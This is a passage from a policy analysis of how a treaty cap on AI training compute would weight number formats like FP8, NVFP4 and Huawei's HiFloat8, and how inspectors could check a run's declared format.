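Token counts alone overstate what a developer gains from a low-precision format, because each operation may contribute less to training. Multiplying each run's allowed operations by the illustrative exchange rate for its format gives a rough estimate of the equivalent amount of BF16 training. The figures below are relative to a BF16 run at the cap.

| Developer | Unweighted | Bit-length weighting | Illustrative exchange rates |
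|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, BF16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ascend 950DT, HiFloat8 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia chip, NVFP4 with 15% BF16 | 0.75 | 2.06 | 1.00 |

The last column is 1 throughout because the table uses the same rates to count operations and to value them. In a real treaty, any error in the rates would move that column away from 1 and give some developers an advantage.

By this measure, 910C owners do best under the unweighted count and worst under bit-length weighting, which would legally let a rival with newer chips do about twice as much useful training as they could. There are many 910C owners, since the chip is still a sizeable part of Huawei's output.

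Developers do use the 910C for large models. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, June 2026) reports that the team used 1,000 of these chips. Post-training means further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. At 40% utilisation, the same number of chips would perform 10^24 operations in 37 days. They would reach 10^23, the amount MIRI's draft agreement allows for post-training existing models, in less than four days. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers have done well in inference but are struggling with training.

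Under bit-length weighting, a 910C owner could reduce its disadvantage somewhat by training in INT8, since each INT8 operation would count half as much as a 16-bit one, but it would be adopting a less common training method because of an accounting rule.

American developers gain most from bit-length weighting today, since they can use both FP8 and NVFP4. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US lead in AI among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. An unweighted cap would add to that loss, because developers with better chips could no longer use them to train larger models. Bit-length weighting would restore part of the advantage of having better chips, but it would also loosen the cap.

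### As Chinese chips gain 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

Most of this imbalance depends on the 910C, which Huawei is already replacing with the Ascend 950. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, a Xinhua news agency report by 董 and 白 (2026), describes Huawei's "supernodes", each of which links up to 1,024 of the new chips to work as one computer. With 950DTs training in HiFloat8 at 40% utilisation, one supernode would take about a month to do 10^24 operations and two months to use up the bit-weighted allowance.

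A developer's nationality is only a rough guide to the number format it uses, because developers outside China may also use Huawei's Ascend chips. According to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026), Huawei planned to open its Ascend 950 cloud service in China on 30 September and in other markets on 30 November. A rule that disadvantaged training in HiFloat8 would affect any customer who used that format, while a Chinese company that trained on Nvidia chips instead would be unaffected.

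Under bit-length weighting, a Chinese developer's allowance doubles from 1.67 trillion tokens to 3.33 trillion when it moves from the 910C to the 950. American developers using NVFP4 still get 4.6 trillion, but their advantage in useful training is small, about 2.06 against 1.90. It disappears if an NVFP4 operation is worth 0.64 of a BF16 operation instead of 0.7. The 950 can also train in MXFP4, which would cut the chip-days needed for 10^24 operations from 31,500 to about 22,700 if 15% of the operations stayed in BF16, as in the NVFP4 recipes.

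Huawei's next generation, the Ascend 960, adds HiFloat4, which would count as 4 bits like NVFP4. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR will be twice as fast as expected in 4-bit arithmetic. If the expectation was the 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s on Huawei's 2025 roadmap, the new figure is about 8 × 10^15. Under an unweighted cap, the new format and extra speed would let developers finish training sooner but would not enlarge the permitted model.

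The date of a treaty could therefore affect what each side wants from it. While many Chinese developers still train on 910Cs, China has a reason to oppose bit-length weighting. After they switch to newer chips, weighting could let developers in both countries train more under the cap, so they would share an interest in it. Negotiators who want an unweighted count are more likely to find that it suits China now than in two or three years.

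### A higher cap

Well-funded developers in either country can get enough chips to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP. This would change at 10^27, the level at which *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* propose banning training runs. The table shows how long a cluster of 100,000 chips would take to reach that cap.

| Chip and format | Unweighted | Bit-length weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, BF16 | 370 days | 370 days |
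| Ascend 950DT, HiFloat8 | 315 days | 630 days |
| Nvidia B300, NVFP4 | 34 days | 93 days |

A Chinese developer would gain little from being allowed twice as many HiFloat8 operations if it needed nearly two years to perform them. An American developer with the same number of B300s could use its larger allowance in about three months. Bit-length weighting at this level would help American developers even after Huawei's chips supported every low-precision format, because the supply and speed of their chips would limit Chinese developers.

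There is a similar gap in national chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 880,000 H100s in TPP and Nvidia's about 23 million. A bit-weighted cap of 10^27 allows about 29 million H100-days of training, which would take about 33 days on all the chips Huawei makes this year and little more than one day on all of Nvidia's. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese developers can also buy or rent foreign chips, so the comparison exaggerates their shortage, but it suggests that the choice of counting rule matters most to Chinese developers when the cap is low.

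DeepSeek may be planning to make up for the difference in speed by using a very large number of chips. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek plans a cluster of 950DTs that would draw about a gigawatt.

### Does HiFloat8 need a rule of its own?

HiFloat8 needs no special rule under an unweighted count, which ignores number format, or under bit-length weighting, which treats it like any other 8-bit format.

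A treaty with exchange rates would have to set one for HiFloat8, and the relevant evidence would depend on what the rate measured. American negotiators could argue for a rate near 1 by citing Xu's comparison of HiFloat8's precision with FP16's, while Chinese negotiators could argue for 0.5 by citing his comparison of its efficiency with FP8's. In the worked example, the cap would allow 1.67 trillion tokens at a rate of 1 and 3.33 trillion at 0.5.

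With rates based on training loss, the choice of format matters less. If FP8 had a rate of 0.95 and HiFloat8 started at 1 because nobody had tested it at scale, an FP8 developer could train on about 5% more tokens than a HiFloat8 developer. Huawei's customers could also avoid this difference by using FP8 or MXFP8, which the 950 runs at the same speed as HiFloat8. They would lose the convenience of a single format for both passes of training, but would have the same allowance as an Nvidia user.

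### Which formats each rule encourages

An unweighted cap favors the format that gets the most learning out of each operation, which gives BF16 a slight advantage over FP8. Most developers would probably still train in FP8, accepting a small loss of quality for its speed. A developer with plenty of chips who wants the best possible model might use BF16, at least for the last part of the run. The 4-bit formats become less attractive close to the cap but remain useful for smaller runs that it does not restrict.

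Bit-length weighting pushes developers away from 16-bit arithmetic. FP32 offers no advantage because it would count twice as much as 16-bit arithmetic, while FP8 is the easy choice because it nearly doubles the useful training allowed. In the estimates above, the gain from NVFP4 over FP8 is between nothing and about 8%, so whether developers would move on to NVFP4 depends on how well it trains.

Developers would also want to remove the remaining BF16 layers from 4-bit runs, because those layers make up 15% of the operations but about 40% of the total counted against the cap. If a developer could run them in FP8 without harming the model, its allowance would rise by a quarter, from 2.8 × 10^24 operations to 3.5 × 10^24, with no change to the treaty. The useful training in the run would rise from about 2.1 times that of a BF16 run to 2.6 times.

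With accurate exchange rates, the developer could choose the fastest format, because every format would allow the same amount of useful training. Using up the cap on B300s would take about 11,600 chip-days in BF16, 6,100 in FP8 and 4,500 in NVFP4. If a format's rate is too low, though, developers will favour it for the extra allowance. They would also have a reason to keep improvements secret. If a developer published a better NVFP4 recipe, the treaty body could raise the format's rate, which would reduce the number of operations that developer was allowed.

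### What officials and experts have said about compute metrics

The US government weights operations by bit length when it rates chips, but not when it sets thresholds for training runs. Chinese officials usually describe capacity in EFLOPS, or 10^18 FLOP/s. None of this concerns an international cap on training, so it is only indirect evidence of what either government would accept.

Chinese figures for computing capacity often omit the number format. A national plan translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35% of it for AI. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports that Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, put China's AI computing capacity at 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100s if he meant FP16, or about 400,000 if he meant FP8.

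Local documents are sometimes more precise, but they use different formats. The Beijing municipal government defines a data centre's computing power in FP32. Another city's plan has separate targets for general computing in FP32, AI computing in FP16 and supercomputing in FP64.

If Chinese negotiators carried the FP16 convention over to a treaty's limits on clusters, it would work against them. An FP16 limit would let American developers keep more than twice as many Rubin chips outside monitoring as a TPP limit would, while the Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100 under either limit. China might do better with TPP, the rating that the United States designed for its export controls.

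Independent experts also tend to use one measure for chips and another for training runs. Epoch AI uses an unweighted count in its database of models but compares the output of Huawei and Nvidia in TPP. Scher and colleagues, who also give low-bit training no discount, rate clusters by speed because they consider it a more relevant property of a chip than memory or other features. Koopmanschap and Barten list FLOP, FLOP/s and TPP as possible bases for a threshold without choosing one. Two of the eight proposals they compare include limits on the speed and precision at which chips can run. Inspectors could use such limits to keep a chip out of its fastest low-bit formats, which would make the exchange rate for each format matter less.

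## Can an inspector tell which format a training run used?

Inspectors can't yet determine a run's number format from outside the chips. Published methods can distinguish training from other work, or estimate how many operations a run took if the inspector already knows the format. The most direct check is to repeat part of the training and compare the results, which requires the developer's model and data.

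### What an inspector has to establish under each rule

Under an unweighted cap, the architecture-based count needs only the model's size and the number of training tokens. Bit-length weighting and exchange rates also need the format, and one label for the whole run is not enough, because a developer could call it an FP8 run even if only the forward pass used FP8. For example, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 operations. That is 4.8 × 10^24 bit-operations if both passes use FP8, but 8.0 × 10^24, or two-thirds more, if the forward pass uses FP8 and the backward pass uses BF16.

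The weight also depends on both inputs to each multiplication. In the backward pass, the chip multiplies gradients by parameters and by activations, and under the export-control definition the longer input sets the bit length. FP8 parameters therefore do not lower the weight of these multiplications if the gradients stay in BF16. An inspector would need to know the formats of the parameters, activations and gradients for each group of layers.

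The inspector would also need to know the date of any change in format. Suppose a developer does 85% of its operations in NVFP4 and 15% in BF16, then switches entirely to BF16 for the last fifth of the tokens. The average bit length rises from 5.8 to 7.8, so an inspector who missed the switch would undercount the bit-operations by about a quarter.

### How big is the error from a wrong format?

An inspector who assumes the wrong format will also get the wrong count of operations when estimating it from hardware, because a chip's peak speed depends on the format. The table shows the total the inspector would calculate, as a multiple of the true number of operations. In the table, the 4-bit runs do 15% of their operations in BF16, and utilisation is the same in every format.

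| Chip and run | Inspector assumes FP16 | Inspector assumes the smallest format in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, FP8 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia B200, 4-bit | 0.36 | 1.45 |
| Nvidia B300, 4-bit | 0.29 | 1.75 |
| Nvidia Rubin, FP8 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia Rubin, 4-bit | 0.25 | 2.16 |
| Ascend 950DT, HiFloat8 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Ascend 950DT, 4-bit | 0.38 | 1.40 |

An inspector who assumed FP16 for a B200 run done entirely in 4 bits would count only a quarter of its operations. The error is smaller if the low-precision run also has lower utilisation. At the speeds measured in *MOSS*, an inspector who used the BF16 speed and utilisation for an FP8 run would undercount by about 25%.

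The European Commission lets developers use any estimation method as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. It allows this margin partly because developers may have to estimate before training ends. A developer that reports 10^24 operations may have used up to 1.3 × 10^24. If it trained in FP8 on H100s but calculated its total from their FP16 speed, the true total would be 2 × 10^24, and the error would be more than three times the margin.

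The Commission tells developers who use several types of chip to average the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type, but it doesn't say how to average across formats when a run mixes them. For the 4-bit run on a B200, weighting the NVFP4 and BF16 speeds by their shares of the operations gives 8.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The correct average is 6.9 × 10^15, because the chip spends 41% of its matrix-multiplication time on the slower BF16 work. A developer that weighted by operations would overstate its total by 29%, just inside the margin. A treaty should specify that the average is weighted by time.

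### Assuming the smallest format

Erben and colleagues advise using the smallest format's peak speed for a chip that trains one model in FP16 while running another in FP8. Utilisation logs record how busy the chip is but do not separate the two jobs. They accept the resulting overestimate because the purpose is to catch risky models, and they expect such sharing to be rare in the largest training runs.

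If an H100 spends 80% of its busy time on FP16 training and 20% on FP8 inference, the smallest-format rule gives a count 1.7 times the operations the chip performed and 2.5 times the operations it used for training. The rule also overstates the operations in a single 4-bit run that keeps some layers in BF16, by 40% on the Ascend 950DT and by more than a factor of two on Rubin.

An inspector who knew only the chip model would have to assume that the run used the smallest format the chip supports. The calculated total for a BF16 run on Rubin would be 8.75 times the true one, so the run would reach a cap of 10^24 after about 1.1 × 10^23 real operations. This would give developers a strong reason to prove which format they used, which is sensible because they hold the evidence. But it would put a heavier burden on owners of newer chips. The owner of an Ascend 910C would have no smaller format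 to rule out unless the rule also covered INT8.

### Comparing the two counts

An inspector with both counts can look for a wrong format by calculating the utilisation they imply:

implied utilisation = architecture-based count / (chips × time × assumed peak speed)

Suppose a developer declares a model and token count that come to 2.0 × 10^24 operations, and its records show 1,000 H100s running for 29 days. Those chips could do at most 2.5 × 10^24 operations in FP16 in that time, so the implied utilisation is 80%. The usual range is 20% to 60%, so an inspector would have reason to ask whether the run was really in FP8, which would imply 40%. On B200s, a 4-bit run at 40% utilisation would imply 110% at the FP16 speed, which is impossible, so either the developer used a faster format or one of its other figures is wrong.

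The comparison is less reliable for detecting a twofold difference. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two even when nobody is cheating, and by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models. They suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. No error in the table is that large, so inspectors would miss them all under a treaty that adopted this threshold.

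They also recommend reporting the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which would partly hide a format error. If the hardware-based figure is half the true total and the architecture-based figure is correct, the harmonic mean is a third too low. An inspector should resolve the difference between the estimates before averaging them.

A dishonest developer can make the two counts agree by training in FP8, declaring FP16, and reporting half the tokens it used. Both counts then come to half the true total. This works even under an unweighted cap, because the inspector needs the format to check the token count against the hardware. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's own figures cannot rule out fraud, and suggest inferring chip-hours from energy use as a further check. That would expose a developer who hid chips, but the inspector would still need to know the format to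 convert chip-hours into operations.

### Estimating operations from outside

Two small experiments in 2026 tested whether an inspector could estimate a run's operations without seeing its code. The researcher ran short training jobs on random data, measured the chips' power draw, and compared the estimates with exact totals from a software counter. The simplest version of the estimator was

operations ≈ (energy above idle − overhead power × time) / energy per operation

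Jobs with known totals supplied the overhead power and the energy per operation. Other jobs then tested the formula.

The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board Nvidia computer, and trained only in FP32. With memory activity as an extra input, the average error over 21 jobs was 4.5%. The second used two V100s and 88 jobs, all in FP16. Power alone gave a median error of 12.9%, while adding memory activity and traffic between the chips raised it to 15.1%. A small neural network that used all three signals reduced the median error to 10.4%.

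The researcher then tried to fool the estimators, for example by using unusually large batches of data. The strongest attack raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single estimate of the number of operations was 41% too low.

Neither experiment recovered the number format. Both kept it fixed, so the energy-per-operation figure already matched the format in use. The researcher expected a change of format to confuse the estimator but saw no advantage for a cheater in moving from FP16 to FP32, which takes more energy for the same training. On an H100, however, a cheater could move down to FP8. If the chip drew the same power while doing twice as many operations, an estimator calibrated on FP16 would report half the true total, a bigger error than any of the attacks produced.

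Other experiments identify the type of work. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. It was not designed to identify formats. Its features exclude the overall size of the current, and most of the useful signal lies below 20 kHz, where it follows slow events such as the dip in power when the optimiser updates the parameters. The classifier could detect a change of format only if the change altered that pattern.

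Comparing a chip's activity with its declared work might adapt better to different number formats. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded an H200's supply current during permitted work and flagged later activity that looked different. The check caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing hidden training. An inspector could try recording a run in its declared format and flagging departures from that recording, but Kimpson's results do not show whether this would detect a switch from BF16 to FP8.

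The recording is also a weak point, because a developer could run the wrong format while the inspector made it. Kimpson found a similar problem with hidden training. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold stopped the check from detecting one kind of disguised run.

### Counters and logs

The chip has the information an inspector wants, but that information is hard to read reliably. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses and power. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so the survey considers them the weakest option against a determined cheater. It estimates that a secure on-chip meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

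A total FLOP counter would be enough for an unweighted cap. A cap weighted by bit length would need a separate total for each bit length, and a cap that uses exchange rates might need one for each format. One design in the survey might provide these totals. It places a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor every instruction sent to the AI chip, and an instruction normally specifies the type of number it works on.

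Even accurate counter readings need interpretation. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small AI computers, multiplied the matrix instruction counts from Nvidia's profiling tool by 2,048 to get FLOP, a factor that comes from the chip's design. If one instruction performs twice as many operations in FP8 as in FP16, an inspector who applies the FP16 factor to an FP8 run will count only half its operations.

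Erben and colleagues point out that hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which makes individual chip logs unwieldy, so they suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole run. Averages are reasonable for an unweighted count, but they would hide a switch from NVFP4 to BF16 near the end of the run.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about monitored facilities. They expect a combination of inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms and re-running of declared work to prevent violations, largely because inspectors can shut the chips down when doubts remain. But a shutdown can't establish how many BF16-equivalent operations a finished run used.

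### Re-running part of the work

An inspector could test the format more directly by repeating some of the training. The developer would save the model at regular intervals and commit to those copies, for example by giving the inspector a digital fingerprint of each. The inspector would later repeat randomly chosen intervals with the same data in the declared format and compare the resulting parameters. Repeating 1% of a run at the 10^24 cap would take 10^22 operations, the size at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring a run.

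Results from different chips rarely match exactly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measures the differences when a verifier repeats work on its own devices. For training in BF16, errors in the recomputed parameters were small but grew as the verifier repeated longer stretches. For inference, BF16 errors were large enough that tampering could go undetected, and using FP32 reduced them by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

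These results suggest that an inspector could tell BF16 training from FP8 training. BF16 has four more mantissa bits than E4M3, so its rounding steps are 16 times finer, and using the wrong format should produce differences well above the noise between devices. The inspector could also repeat the interval in several formats and see which one fits best. Two 8-bit formats would be harder to tell apart. A treaty would need a trial to set the tolerance.

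Checking inference takes less computation than checking training, since inspectors can sample a tiny part of it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that repeating 50 batches a day would need about three server processors. For training, inspectors have to check the whole chain from the first saved copy of the model to the last, or a developer could add undeclared steps in between.

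### Formats documented mainly by their vendor

HiFloat8 causes inspectors less difficulty than they might expect from its unfamiliar layout. Huawei's researchers have published the layout, and every HiFloat8 value fits exactly in BF16, so a foreign inspector could simulate HiFloat8 multiplication on Nvidia chips. The format has only 256 codes, so Huawei could publish the results of all 65,536 possible multiplications for inspectors to check.

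As with the MX formats, though, the layout lets the chipmaker decide how to add up products. It also does not specify how Huawei's software chooses scaling factors. Small differences in these steps accumulate over a long run. If an inspector's simulation disagreed with the developer's result, the developer could blame undocumented behaviour in the chip, and the inspector could not easily refute this. Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with NVFP4, because they would have to get most of its details from Nvidia.

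Timing would not help an inspector tell HiFloat8 from FP8 or MXFP8 on the Ascend 950, which runs all three at the same speed. This would matter only if a treaty gave HiFloat8 its own exchange rate, because a developer could then train in one 8-bit format and declare whichever had the lowest rate.

To settle the question, Huawei and Nvidia would have to publish rounding and summation rules, test results, and the peak speed of their matrix units in each format. They would also have to give inspectors access to chips on which to repeat the work. Developers would have to supply the saved models and data for the sampled intervals, with a schedule of the formats used for each type of input. Erben and colleagues already recommend that developers report numerical precision before training. For a weighted cap, developers would have to report it for each group of layers and include every change during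 the run.
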